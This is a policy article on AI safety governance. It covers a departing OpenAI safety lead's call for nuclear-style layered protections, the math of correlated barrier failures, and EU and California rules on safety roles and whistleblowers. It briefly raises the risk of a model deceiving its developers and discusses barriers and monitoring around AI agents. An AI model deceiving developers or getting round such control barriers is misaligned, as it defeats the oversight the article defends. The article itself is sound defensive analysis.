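David Robinson, who had resigned the week before, made a broader complaint in an essay for The Atlantic. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, and that this approach becomes too dangerous as AI grows more capable. He described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but wrote that a company sprinting "from one launch to the next" was not careful enough.

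Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear plants and busy airports, where several layers of protection and slow planning prevent one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He thinks new rules and laws are not enough without a change of culture and a new science of controlling AI agents. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring, and making sure that its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*).

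Layers of protection work well only if they fail for different reasons. If each of three barriers fails one time in ten, independently of the others, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If a single cause, such as a wrong assumption about what agents can reach, also disables all three one time in a hundred, the chance that they all fail rises to about one in 91. Adding a fourth barrier with the same weakness would hardly help. A company would do better to find the shared weakness, which usually requires someone who can examine the work of several teams.

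The nuclear comparison has limits. Engineers understand how a reactor can overheat and can calculate how much cooling it needs, but nobody can yet calculate how likely a new model is to deceive its developers. Nuclear operators also run similar equipment for decades, while AI companies change their systems every few months. Robinson accepts part of this when he asks for a new science. Copying every nuclear procedure would probably slow AI companies a lot, and some procedures would have no useful equivalent in AI.

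Other nuclear practices would take much less time. American plants have resident inspectors from the national regulator, who can go almost anywhere on the site and do not need the operator's permission to report what they see. The assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, are there at the companies' invitation. A company could also require two people to approve any change to the barriers around an AI agent, and each approval might take minutes.

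### Europe's code of practice

Laws in the EU and California now require companies to take some safety measures that used to be voluntary. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act.

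The code asks a company to assign four kinds of responsibility:

- **Oversight** belongs to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** of the risks belongs to executives who manage them, such as the heads of research and product.
- **Support and monitoring** belongs to an executive who does not also run the research or products that create the risk.
- **Assurance**, meaning checks on whether the other arrangements work, belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit.

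The third point is close to what the Columbia investigators wanted. It does not fit well with OpenAI's decision in July to put safety under a research leader, although OpenAI could still satisfy the point by giving the monitoring job to a different executive.

The code also requires companies to give the people with these responsibilities suitable resources, including staff, money, computing power and information. It sets no minimum amounts, so a company could give a safety team too little computing power and still argue that the amount was suitable. The code expects companies to let staff challenge decisions about risk, to remind staff of their whistleblower policies every year, and not to retaliate against people who report concerns to the authorities.

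A company that signs the code also promises not to proceed with a model unless it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. This duty falls on the company and doesn't give any safety employee a veto. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. It can now fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater. The EU's general protection for whistleblowers was due to cover breaches of the Act from the same date.

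### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers safety staff more directly. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by an AI system without meaningful human oversight.

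Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also let these employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. The developer must update the employee every month on its response, and normally tell its officers and directors about such reports every quarter. These rules make a safety warning advice that managers must answer, at least for the most serious dangers. They should cause little delay, because a release doesn't have to wait for the reply.

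If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. If she wins, she can also recover legal fees. These protections would have changed little for Axon's advisers, who were not employees, and they may not help most ethics staff, whose concerns about fairness or privacy rarely involve harm on the scale of 50 deaths. If a company makes safety everyone's job, as Musk prefers, and gives nobody specific responsibility for dangerous incidents, an engineer who reports one may have to prove that the law covers her.

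SB 53 also limits who may receive a protected report. An employee can go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. An outside evaluator such as METR is not on the list, so an employee who takes a warning only to an embedded assessor has less protection than one who takes it to the attorney general.
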